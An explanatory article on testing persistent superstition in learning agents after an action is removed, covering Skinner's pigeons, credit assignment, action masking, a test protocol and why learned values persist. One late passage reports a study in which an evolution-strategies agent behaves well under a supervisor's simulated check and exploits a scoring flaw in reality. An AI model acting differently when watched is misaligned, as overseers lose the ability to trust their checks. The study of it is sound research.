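# Testing for persistent superstition in learning agents after an action is removed

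## What superstition means for a learning agent

In research on learning, a superstition is a learned preference for an action, produced by rewards that the action did not cause. Researchers have looked for superstitions in animals, people and computer programs that learn from reward. One way to test how deep such a preference goes is to remove an action after training and measure how much of the learner's preference stays on similar actions. The result is hard to interpret without a clear definition of superstition, and most of the difficulty in defining it is deciding what it means for an action to cause a reward.

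### Skinner's pigeons

The usual starting point is a 1948 experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He kept pigeons at 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day, where a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner had not seen any of these movements to any noticeable degree while the birds were getting used to the cage, before the feedings began.

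Skinner explained the rituals by accidental pairing. A bird happens to be making some movement when the hopper appears, so it tends to make that movement more often. If the next feeding comes soon enough, it is likely to catch the bird making the same movement again. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. On this account, short intervals should work better than long ones, because a bird that waits longer makes more movements that no food follows. Skinner did find fifteen seconds very effective and one minute much less so, though in one case he extended the interval to two minutes without weakening a ritual that had already formed.

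Skinner also tried to get rid of a ritual. With the clock off and no food coming, one bird made more than 10,000 sideways hops before it nearly stopped. Psychologists call it extinction when a behaviour fades because the learner performs it and no reward follows. When Skinner restarted the clock, the hop came back. He extinguished it again and restarted the clock once more, and this time the bird picked up a walking pattern and never returned to the hop. The same bird in the same cage ended up with a different ritual, which is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that chance determines the movement, though it is an anecdote about one pigeon.

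Later researchers have challenged the explanation. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner's report omits basic details such as the number of sessions, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, think that much of the behaviour may be ordinary foraging. Skinner wrote in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration, but this supports the observation more than the explanation. Even if his explanation is wrong for pigeons, the mechanism he proposed is easy to state for an artificial learner, and an experimenter can inspect what such a learner has learned rather than infer it from behaviour.

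### Reward, value and credit

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define its main parts. The reward is a single number that the environment sends the agent at each step. The policy is the agent's way of behaving, a mapping from the situations it perceives (its states) to the actions it takes, and it may be random in part. A value is a prediction of how much reward will come in the long run. The kind that matters most here is the action value, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

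Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.

The agent doesn't know these values and has to estimate them from its own history, so coincidences in that history can distort the estimates. Many tasks give rewards only rarely. In most games, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, only the final position carries a reward, and the learning method must pass it back to the moves that came before. Working out which of those moves deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem. Sutton and Barto trace it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions that may have been involved in it.

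A common answer is to credit the actions closest in time to the reward. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in 1911 that animals strengthen whichever responses satisfaction accompanies or closely follows. His Law of Effect doesn't require the response to have caused the satisfaction. Many reinforcement learning programs do something similar with eligibility traces, which are fading records of the agent's recent states and actions. When a reward arrives, each recent action gets credit in proportion to what remains of its trace, so an action that did nothing to produce the reward still gets credit if it came at the right moment. Such accidents tend to average out over a long and varied history, but an agent's history may be short and repetitive.

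In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), every player on a team received the same reward, and a team was penalised whenever its opponents scored, so agents were regularly rewarded and penalised for things other players had done. The paper calls such agents "susceptible to superstition", and the developers increased the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update, to prevent it. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) applies the same word to a game-playing agent that went to a particular spot to wait for a payout that would have come anyway.

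### An agent with four actions

In an invented example, an agent has four actions. Pressing a lever gives a reward of 1 every time, while tapping a panel and idling in either of two ways have no effect. After training, the agent's learned values are 1.0 for the lever, 0.3 for the tap and 0 for each idle action.

The 0.3 could come from training in short rounds in which the agent often tapped the panel just before it pressed the lever. Suppose its learning rule gives full credit to the last action before a reward and half credit to the action before that. If a rewarded lever press came right after 60 percent of taps, the average credit per tap is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The idle actions never came right before a rewarded lever press, so they got no credit.

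In this example "value" means only the payment that an action itself brings about, so the true values are 1, 0, 0 and 0. (In longer tasks Q also counts what the agent goes on to earn afterwards, and even a useless action can have a high value. The mistake then shows up as a gap between two useless actions that leave the agent in the same position.)

A value is not yet behaviour. The agent needs a rule that turns its values into choices, and two rules are common. Under epsilon-greedy, the agent takes the action with the highest value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. With |A| actions available and no tie for the top, that comes to:

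π(a | s) = 1 − ε + ε/|A| for the highest-valued action, and ε/|A| for every other action

Softmax, which Murphy calls Boltzmann exploration, grades the choice by value instead:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), with the sum running over all available actions b

The number τ is the temperature. When τ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and a high τ brings the action probabilities closer together.

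Epsilon-greedy uses only the order of the actions' estimated values, while softmax also responds to how far apart they are. Murphy compares the rules for two actions, with ε at 0.1 and τ at 1. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, epsilon-greedy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.05 and 0.95, while softmax chooses them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55. When the estimates are 1 and 9, the epsilon-greedy probabilities stay the same, but softmax almost never chooses the worse action.

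For the agent with the lever, the same arithmetic gives:

| Action | Learned value | True value | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | Softmax (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 1.0 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.66 |
| Panel tap | 0.3 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| First idle action | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Second idle action | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.09 |

An action's policy mass is the probability that the policy gives it. Under epsilon-greedy, the tap has the same policy mass as each idle action, so an observer who saw only the choices would find no superstition, even though the wrong value is still in memory. Under softmax, the tap does stand out, with 0.16 compared with 0.09 for each idle action. But the agent gives that 0.09 to actions it has learned nothing good about, so some policy mass on a useless action is not by itself a sign of superstition. The amount also depends heavily on the temperature, which the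 programmer chooses. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with the same learned value of 0.3 for the tap would choose it less than once in a thousand choices.

### What it means for an action to cause reward

Calling the tap useless is a claim about contingency, the difference between the chance of reward after an action and the chance of reward without it:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

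Skinner designed his experiment so that food was equally likely whether or not a bird performed the action, which made ΔP zero. He wrote that "the food would appear as often if the pigeon did nothing", then corrected himself to say if it did something else.

ΔP can be misleading when its two probabilities come from the training log. Suppose reward arrived in 60 percent of the rounds in which the agent tapped the panel and in 20 percent of the rounds in which it didn't. The log then gives ΔP = 0.4 even though the panel has no effect, because the agent tended to press the lever, which does produce reward, in the same rounds as it tapped. If a tester decides by coin toss in which rounds the agent taps, and leaves the lever presses unchanged, the two percentages become equal and ΔP drops to zero. This second value is the one relevant to superstition.

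Skinner conceded that it was "perhaps not quite correct" to speak of conditioning without any prior contingency, because a pigeon behaves fairly uniformly in the seconds after it has eaten. Food delivered every fifteen seconds therefore keeps arriving after the same few movements. The bird experiences a real correlation between movement and food, even though the movement doesn't affect the food.

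An experiment with people is roughly similar to the case of the lever and the panel. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study by Catania and Cutts in which presses on one button earned rewards at unpredictable times, about every thirty seconds on average, and presses on a second button never earned anything. Most participants pressed both. They stopped pressing the useless button once the experimenters added a changeover delay, which keeps a reward from coming straight after a switch between buttons. This would be expected if rewards that came just after the useless presses had been reinforcing them. However, Ingvarsson and Fernandez think the change in the reward schedule may itself have produced some of the effect.

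### Superstition and obsolete learning

Suppose instead that the panel worked throughout training and gave a reward of 1 on 30 percent of taps, until the tester disconnected it at the end. The learned value is again 0.3, and both choice rules give the same probabilities as before. An agent that keeps tapping the disconnected panel behaves exactly like the superstitious agent, but it has made no mistake about its training. Here this is called obsolete learning, meaning a preference for an action that caused reward in training but no longer can.

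The lever is an even clearer case. If the tester cuts its wire, the agent will go on valuing it at 1.0 for some time, and nobody would call that a superstition. Sutton and Barto explain why this lag is normal in model-free agents, which store values without a model of how the environment works. They imagine a rat that has learned which turns in a maze lead to the best food. If one goal box starts to deliver a different reward, a model-free rat has to run the maze again, possibly many times, before its stored values reflect the change.

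Removal alone therefore cannot prove superstition. If a tester disables an action and the agent still prefers it, or prefers something similar, the test shows that the preference persisted after the conditions that produced it had ended. Whether the preference was ever spurious depends on what the action did during training, which cannot be determined from the learned values or the choices at test. The tester has to know how the training environment worked, or have varied the action independently before disabling it.

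Research on animals doesn't always distinguish obsolete learning from superstition. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, much of the work that followed Skinner's paper first trained pigeons to peck a key for food, then delivered the food whether or not they pecked. A bird that keeps pecking is at first showing obsolete learning, because its pecks used to produce the food. If accidental pairings of pecks and food then keep the pecking going, it becomes something closer to superstition, and it may be impossible to tell from the pecking alone when that change happens.

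### When a superstition counts as persistent

A superstition is *persistent* if it is stronger than in the controls and survives a stated amount of contrary experience.

A preference for a useless action counts as superstition only if it is stronger than the preference in a control. For the softmax agent, the relevant measure is the difference between the 0.16 on the tap and the 0.09 on an equally useless action with no link to past reward. A control can also be a whole learner, such as a yoked control, which receives another learner's rewards regardless of its own actions.

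A superstitious preference must come from rewards that the action did not cause. This rules out a preference for tapping a panel that used to produce rewards. It also rules out a preference the agent had before it received any reward, such as a built-in tendency to tap things.

The superstition also has to survive contrary experience, in which the agent takes the action and gets no reward, or gets the reward without taking the action. A test should state how much contrary experience the agent had, because almost any learned value looks persistent if the test is short enough. Suppose the agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time. Ten unrewarded taps then lower the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.1, so a superstition that is still visible after three taps is unremarkable, but one still at full strength after a thousand would need explaining. Taps are a better measure than hours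 or total choices because the epsilon-greedy agent in the table taps only about once in forty choices, and so would need about four hundred choices to make ten taps.

Skinner's pigeon hopped more than 10,000 times without reward, which is good evidence that the behaviour survived. Later researchers dispute that accidental pairing with food caused the hopping. Skinner compared the birds only with their own behaviour before the food began, so it is unknown how much the same bird would have hopped without the accidental pairings.

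## How an action is removed and what is then measured

Skinner could stop the food, but he couldn't stop the pigeon from hopping. A tester who works with a computer program has more options and can take away the action itself. Six interventions are common, and they leave different things to measure:

| Intervention | Can the agent still choose the action? | What happens if it does | What the tester can measure |
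|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the action | No | – | The action's score before the mask, and preferences among the remaining actions |
| Disable it | Yes | Nothing | How often the agent still chooses it |
| Execute another action in its place | Yes | The substitute runs | Chosen actions compared with executed ones |
| Delete it and supply a look-alike | No, though a language model can still write its name | An error, or no response | Use of the look-alike, and calls to the missing action |
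| Remove the cue that prompted it | Yes | It works as before | The difference between choices with and without the cue |
| Cut its link to reward | Yes | It runs, but reward no longer depends on it | How the preference declines |

### The six interventions

A neural network policy usually gives each action a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An action mask replaces the logit of an unavailable action with a huge negative number before that conversion. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the example of four actions with equal logits, each with a probability of 0.25. Masking one action reduces its probability to practically zero and raises the other three to 0.33 each.

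The agent hasn't learned anything when that rise occurs. When a tester masks the lever for the softmax agent described earlier, the probability of the useless panel tap rises from 0.16 to 0.48, and the probability of each idle action also rises, from 0.09 to 0.26. The tap is 1.8 times as likely as an idle action both before and after the mask, so a tester should report that ratio rather than the rise, which could be mistaken for a stronger preference for the panel.

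A mask also blocks learning about the masked action. Training adjusts a network using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of each change. Huang and Ontañón show that the gradient is zero for a masked action's logit, the score the network gives that action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) derives the same result for a factory scheduling program. The tester can therefore mask an action after training and still read the score that training gave it. If the action was already masked during training, the score may be little more than the network's starting value.

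A disabled action remains available but has no effect. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the model has to use a hammer. The game prints "nothing" after each failure, and the researchers can measure how strongly the model still prefers the key. Trying the key a second time can still be reasonable, since it also fails one time in five when the lock is normal.

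Disabling an action is suited to actions that used to affect the reward. A superstitious action never did, so the tester can disable only a side effect, such as a click when the agent taps the panel. If the rewards keep coming as before, the agent gets no evidence against its superstition and may even strengthen it.

The environment can also execute a different action from the one the agent chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, use the term virtual policy for the agent's own choice probabilities and empirical policy for the probabilities of the actions that actually run. They treat a mask as a special case, in which the empirical policy is the virtual policy with the forbidden actions set to zero and the rest scaled up. The tester needs a log of both. A log of executed actions would contain no taps even if the agent chose the tap every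 time. (What the agent learns from the substitution depends on its learning algorithm.)

With language models, the tester can delete a tool from the list in the prompt. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes two such tests, built from 296 tools and questions that only the matching tool can answer. In one test the model gets no tools, and in the other it gets an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The researchers count how often the model invents the missing tool or tries to use the irrelevant one. These counts don't show whether training ever rewarded the invented calls, so a superstition test would also need to control the training. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) controls both training and testing. It trains an agent on one set of actions and then replaces them all with new ones, which the agent knows only from observations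 of what they do, such as videos. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible with the new actions, but the same design could expose a misplaced preference.

Removing a cue leaves the action available and working. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems. In one version they added the tag "[REFERENCE]" to the factual questions only. They then gave the model maths problems with and without the tag and calculated:

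ΔTool = (rate of search calls with the cue) − (rate of search calls without it)

The problem is the same in both versions, so a positive difference means that the tag itself prompted searches. The researchers made the same comparison for an untrained model and for one they trained without the tag, in case the tag prompted searches even in models that had not been trained with it.

The last intervention cuts the link between action and reward, usually by withholding the reward. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, gave rats five levers and rewarded them with milk only for pressing the middle one. In the next phase the levers stayed in place but none delivered milk, though the middle one still switched on its usual light. This phase also took place in a chamber with a different smell and appearance, so the loss of milk alone can't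 explain the early drop in pressing.

Other experiments remove more than one thing at once. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*, extinction removed both the food pellets and the light that accompanied them. The researchers then restored the light alone to see how much lever pressing it would bring back. *The effects of passive and active administration of heroin* uses the same sequence and adds yoked rats, whose light comes on when another rat presses its lever.

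A superstitious action coincides with a reward but doesn't cause it, so the tester has no causal link to remove. The tester can instead use a changeover delay, like the one in Catania and Cutts's button experiment, to separate the action from the reward in time.

### Frozen weights and continued training

A program's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If the tester freezes them before removing the action, the test can't change what the agent has learned, so any preference left on an analogue comes from training. If the weights aren't frozen, a preference measured after a hundred choices reflects both the training and what the agent has since unlearned. The useful result is then how fast the preference declines. That speed also depends on the learning rate and on how often the agent tries the action, so a slow decline doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference.

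An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. The puzzle-playing models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues switch tools after repeated failures because the earlier failures are part of their input text. A tester who wants to know what training left behind should therefore take the first measurement before the agent has seen anything fail. A rat's learning can't be switched off, so the closest substitute is to measure its first few presses after the change.

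When training continues with an action masked, the agent can keep its old score for that action for a million steps only because it never gets to try it. The score has persisted without contrary experience, so it doesn't meet the definition of a persistent superstition.

### What to measure

For a program that the tester can inspect, the best readout is usually the set of probabilities or values inside it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues read off the probability of each valid action directly instead of sampling choices. They do this at the same decision points before and after reinforcement learning, and compare the alternative tool A with the default tool D:

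s = p(A) / (p(A) + p(D))

If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to the hammer and 0.3 to the key, s is 0.25, whatever it gives to the other actions. Masking a third action doesn't change s. The same formula works for an analogue and its matched control, with 0.5 meaning no preference between them.

Action values, from which some agents compute their action probabilities, can reveal a superstition that epsilon-greedy hides, and they don't depend on the temperature. Agents that learn a policy directly may not store action values, and their logits are harder to interpret because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The removed action's probability before the mask is applied is also worth recording, because it most directly measures how much the agent would still use the action if it could.

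With animals and people, the tester sees only choices. The first choice after the change is the best measure because the learner hasn't yet had any feedback. *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features* uses a similar measure. Participants pick a card by pressing a left or right key, and see whether it earns them £1. They then choose between different cards, and the researchers check whether a win makes them more likely to press the same key again. But one choice contains very little information, so the method needs many repetitions or many participants.

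Choice rates give more data, but the learner keeps learning while the tester counts. Rates also fall when an animal becomes less active overall. Benavides and colleagues handle the second problem by expressing the presses on each lever as a share of all presses. They also measure how widely the presses spread:

U = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of presses on each lever. U is 0 when every press falls on one lever and about 2.3 when all five get equal shares. U does not measure which lever the animal prefers, so a test for transfer also needs each lever's share.

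Testers should count attempts and successes separately. *StateMirror* (2026) examines hallucinated tool calls by AI coding agents, which are calls based on assumptions that don't fit the agent's environment. At least one such call appears in 46.6 percent of failed runs and 32.3 percent of runs that solved the task. A tester who looked only at success rates would miss the hallucinated calls in the successful runs.

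Failures can also come from opposite behaviours. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts 808 failures that followed temporary tool errors. In 53 percent the model made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with a small change, and in 47 percent it made no call. The wrong calls may be persistence, while making no call is closer to giving up. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the chance that a model calls a tool from the chance that the call leads to a correct result, and a removal test should also measure the two separately.

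### Choosing an analogue and a matched control

An analogue can resemble the removed action in label, place, appearance or effect. The agent might choose an analogue for reasons other than this resemblance, so the test also needs a control action that is equally available and familiar but has no link to past reward.

An analogue by label has a name or description similar to that of the removed action. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, tested a text-game agent with paraphrased action descriptions to see whether it had learned their meaning or just memorised the words. However, a name can attract an agent even if it doesn't resemble the removed action's. *AgentRobustBench* reports models choosing a tool whose name suggests efficiency even though its description lists a higher cost. One remedy is to swap the names of the analogue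 and the control for half of the agents.

When actions differ by place, the obvious analogue is a neighbouring one, such as pressing a lever on either side of the one that used to be rewarded, and a lever further away can be the control. But animals also have favourite places. When Benavides and colleagues rewarded presses on all five levers, three of their six rats still pressed mainly one lever, a different one for each rat. In their other experiment, the rewarded lever was always in the middle, so the control levers were both further from it and nearer to the side walls. Varying which lever is rewarded would separate the effects of these two distances.

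A tester can most easily separate appearance from location by pairing them at random. In *Assigning the right credit to the wrong action*, participants choose between pictures that appear randomly on the left or right, and press the key on that side. Only the picture predicts reward, so any value they attach to the key is misplaced. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports an experiment with 195 participants in which location predicts reward and colour is random. A suitable control for a look-alike picture is a different-looking picture that participants have seen equally often.

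Similarity of effect is the most awkward kind of resemblance to test. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) suggests that an agent could replace a removed action with whichever available action changes the environment most similarly. That choice is sensible rather than superstitious when the effect is useful, so the shared effect in a superstition test must be irrelevant to reward. For example, if the removed panel clicked, the analogue could also click and the control could flash a light.

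Animal experiments often use an inactive lever as a control. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*, this lever was always present and never did anything. The rats also pressed it less during extinction, so some of the drop on the food lever may have been a general loss of activity. An inactive lever is an imperfect control because the rats have had much less practice with it. *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior* used a control card with people. One participant's use of the card averaged 0.01, compared with 0.66 for the target behaviour, so this person wasn't simply trying everything.

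### How much value a look-alike inherits

Some agents don't store a separate value for each action. They calculate it from features, which are numbers that describe the action:

Q(a) = w·φ(a)

Here φ(a) is the list of features and w is a list of learned weights. The dot means that the agent multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. If every feature list has length 1, then φ(a)·φ(b) measures how much two actions overlap, from 1 for identical features to 0 for unrelated ones. (It can also be negative.)

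Suppose w starts at zero and the agent learns only from the panel tap. A standard learning update moves w along φ(tap), so w ends up as a multiple of φ(tap). The learned value of the tap is 0.3, which means that w = 0.3 φ(tap). For a look-alike with an overlap of 0.6:

Q(look-alike) = 0.3 × φ(tap)·φ(look-alike) = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The agent has never tried the look-alike, but already values it at 0.18. If the tester masks the tap, a softmax agent with a temperature of 0.5 will choose the look-alike about 1.4 times as often as an action with a value of 0. An epsilon-greedy agent that also has the lever will choose those two actions equally rarely.

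Suppose the agent has also learned the lever's true value, 1.0, and that the lever has an overlap of 0.2 with the look-alike and none with the tap. This adds 0.2 to the look-alike's value, raising it to 0.38, and more than half of that comes from an action that really worked. A good control would have the same overlap with the lever and none with the tap, so its value would be 0.20. Subtracting this from 0.38 leaves the 0.18 that came from the superstition.

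In the simpler case without the lever, suppose the agent keeps trying the look-alike without reward until the look-alike's value reaches zero. Because the two actions overlap, the tap's value also falls, but only to 0.3 − 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.192. Almost two-thirds of the original superstition would remain when the tester lifted the mask.

A deep network's features change during training, so the tester has to measure their overlap instead of assuming it. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the activity of a network's last shared layer between situations where an action is possible and situations where it isn't. After training with masks, the correlation was about 0.8 to 1.0. Also training the network to predict which actions were possible lowered it to about 0.4. These figures measure overlap between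 situations, but a look-alike test needs overlap between actions. The network of He and colleagues would allow that measurement because it represents each action's text separately from the situation's text. Another option is to learn action features from the contexts in which the actions occur, as in *The Natural Language of Actions* (2019).

### A protocol from training to readout

The following protocol is for an agent that can learn from actions it didn't choose, such as a Q-learning agent, so the tester can decide when the taps happen.

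1. Draw up the reward times before training, so that no action can affect them. Run the environment once with taps and once without, and check that the rewards arrive at the same moments.
2. Choose the action to remove, the analogue and the matched control. Rotate the three roles across agents. Either keep the analogue and the control out of training or make every agent practise them equally.
3. Train the test group with taps inserted shortly before most of the rewards. Train a yoked control group with the same rewards and the same number of taps, but at random moments. Use several random seeds for each group. Yang and colleagues used one seed per run, which makes it hard to know how much of a difference is luck.
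4. Train a third group on a panel that really works and pays about as many rewards. Its preference after removal will be obsolete learning, which gives a useful comparison.
5. Save every agent and freeze a copy. At a fixed set of decision points, record the values or logits and the exact probabilities of the three actions, along with ε or the temperature. Measure the feature overlaps as well. If the test group doesn't value the tap more than the yoked group does, training hasn't produced a superstition and the test should stop here.
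6. Mask the tap in the frozen copies, with the analogue and the control both available. Record the scores before the mask, then calculate p(analogue) / (p(analogue) + p(control)). Sample one first choice from each copy if the results are to be compared with those of animals or people.
7. Make fresh copies, unfreeze them and continue training with the tap masked and all rewards withheld. Insert extra tries where necessary, so that the analogue and the control get equal numbers. Repeat the readings after 10, 100 and 1,000 unrewarded tries of each.
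8. In another set of copies, leave the tap available and withhold the rewards. This measures how quickly the tap itself fades, which the masked copies can't show.
9. Lift the mask from the copies in step 7 and measure the tap again, before the agents have had a chance to try it.
10. Subtract the control's value from the analogue's in each group, then subtract the yoked group's result from the test group's. Report this figure for the frozen copies and after each number of unrewarded tries, and list attempts separately from rewards earned.

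## Why value and probability remain after removal

Most learning rules adjust only what an agent has learned about the actions it takes, so what it learned about an action tends to stay the same after a tester removes that action. A preference for an analogue can fade, but how quickly depends on how often the agent tries the analogue. In neural networks, however, learning about one action can change the values of others.

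### Frozen values

The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table with one value for each pair of state and action. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves, and the max is the highest value of any action a′ in the next state. All other entries in the table stay the same, so a masked panel tap keeps its value of 0.3 however long training continues.

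A look-alike that stays available can lose its value. Suppose it also starts at 0.3, gives no reward and ends the round. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try removes a tenth of the remaining value, which leaves 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ after n tries. The value is just above 0.05 after 17 tries and falls to 0.045 after the 18th.

The number of decisions this takes depends on how often the agent tries the look-alike. An epsilon-greedy agent with four available actions and an ε of 0.1 tries the look-alike 2.5 percent of the time when another action has a higher value, so 18 tries take about 720 decisions. If the look-alike has the highest value of the four, the agent chooses it 92.5 percent of the time and needs only about 20 decisions. If ε is zero and a better action is available, the agent never tries the look-alike and its value stays at 0.3. The agent learns equally fast from each try in all of these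 cases, so a tester should report persistence per try as well as per step.

The amount of earlier practice can matter too. Langlois and Everitt analyse a version of Q-learning in which the learning rate is 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. In a one-step task, this makes the value the average of all the rewards the action has received. If the average is 0.3 after 100 tries, the agent needs more than 500 unrewarded tries to bring it below 0.05. If the average is 0.3 after ten tries, it needs just over 50. This is another reason to give the analogue and its control equal practice.

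### Value passed back from a removed action

The max in the update can spread the value of a removed action to states where that action was never available. For example, a task might have two rooms. In the first, the agent can either collect a reward of 0.5 and finish, or walk to the second, which has a lever worth 1.0 and some idle actions worth nothing. With γ at 0.9, walking is worth 0.9, so the agent walks.

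The tester then masks the lever. Nothing in the second room gives a reward any more, so the agent should collect the 0.5. But if the program still takes the maximum over all actions, including the masked one, the update compares the value of walking with 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. The table already holds that value, so the error is zero and the value stays the same however many times the agent walks to the second room. If there were another room before the first, walking from there would keep a value of 0.81.

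If the program takes the maximum over the available actions only, the value of walking drops below 0.5 after six walks. A tester should check which actions the maximum includes before the test, because otherwise a preference for the route to the panel may come from that calculation rather than from anything durable in what the agent learned. Superstitious value also spreads to the route when the maximum includes masked actions, so a masked tap with a frozen value of 0.3 would keep the value of walking towards it at 0.27.

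A related error, delusional bias, can occur even when no action is removed. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) defines it as backing up a value that depends on a combination of choices that no policy available to the agent can make. In the paper's example, an agent can walk through four states to earn a reward of 2. It can also take an exit at the first state, which gives a reward of 0.3 and has a one in ten chance of leading straight to the last state. The agent calculates its values from only two adjustable weights. One of these weights must be positive for the agent to prefer walking on in the second state, but negative for it to prefer walking on in the third.

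The agent can't represent the full walk, so the best it can do is take the exit and collect the 2 if it reaches the last state, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. Q-learning settles on a policy worth only 0.3. Its updates keep raising the value of walking on in the second state on the assumption that the agent will also walk on in the third, and each such update undermines that assumption. Lu and colleagues argue that more training data doesn't fix this. They propose storing, with each value, the set of policies that could achieve it. They also note that other restrictions on the policy can cause delusional bias, and a mask that isn't applied in the max seems to be one.

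### When a different action runs

Langlois and Everitt also analyse how several algorithms learn when the environment replaces their chosen actions. The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, actions, rewards, discount factor γ, and probabilities of moving between states. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a runs in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act, as well as a mask or a broken motor.

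Whether the lever keeps its value after removal depends on which action the agent updates. Suppose the agent chooses the lever and the environment runs an idle action instead. In Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning, the agent updates the value of the action that ran, so the lever's value stays at 1.0 and the agent continues to choose it indefinitely. If the program updated the chosen action, 29 unrewarded choices would bring the lever's value below 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.1. Two testers could therefore get opposite results from the same agent because they recorded its actions differently.

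Langlois and Everitt compare Q-learning with three other algorithms. Sarsa replaces the max in the update with the value of one next action. Virtual Sarsa samples this action from the agent's policy, while empirical Sarsa uses the action actually executed. Evolution strategies try variations of the whole policy and move towards those that get more reward, without storing action values.

In the main experiment, the agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality. Completing the job pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring pays 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort, which costs 3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same behaviour:

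| Algorithm | Behaviour after training | Does it adapt to the replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality and tries to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor aborts | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and exploits the flaw there | Only when it looks ahead to later steps |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | Yes |

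Whether an algorithm ignores the replacement depends on which values it learns. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa both learn the values that would be correct if every chosen action ran. Earlier researchers had suggested that the difference was between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy ones such as Q-learning. That explanation fails because virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the replacement.

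The persistence of these two algorithms isn't superstition, since the blocked action would have given a reward of 3 if it had been available. Even evolution strategies might keep choosing a removed action if doing so didn't reduce their reward. An agent that chooses a removed action and gets an idle action instead receives the same reward as one that chooses to idle, so there is no pressure to change.

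### Why rare actions are slow to unlearn

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of calculating it from stored values. In a task with a single state, let Q(a) be the average reward for action a and V the average reward under the current policy. The difference, Q(a) − V, is the action's advantage. When the agent takes an action, the update raises or lowers that action's logit in proportion to its advantage, and moves all the other logits slightly the other way. Averaged over everything the agent might do, the effects of the other actions on a's logit cancel out, which leaves:

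expected change in the logit of a = η π(a) [Q(a) − V]

Here η is the learning rate. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula and a version for longer tasks that also depends on how often the agent visits each state.

The factor π(a) makes unlearning slow down as the action becomes less likely. If the useless tap has a probability of 0.16 and the average reward is 0.66, the expected change is about −0.11η. When the tap's probability has fallen to 0.01 and the average reward has risen to 0.99, the expected change is only about −0.01η.

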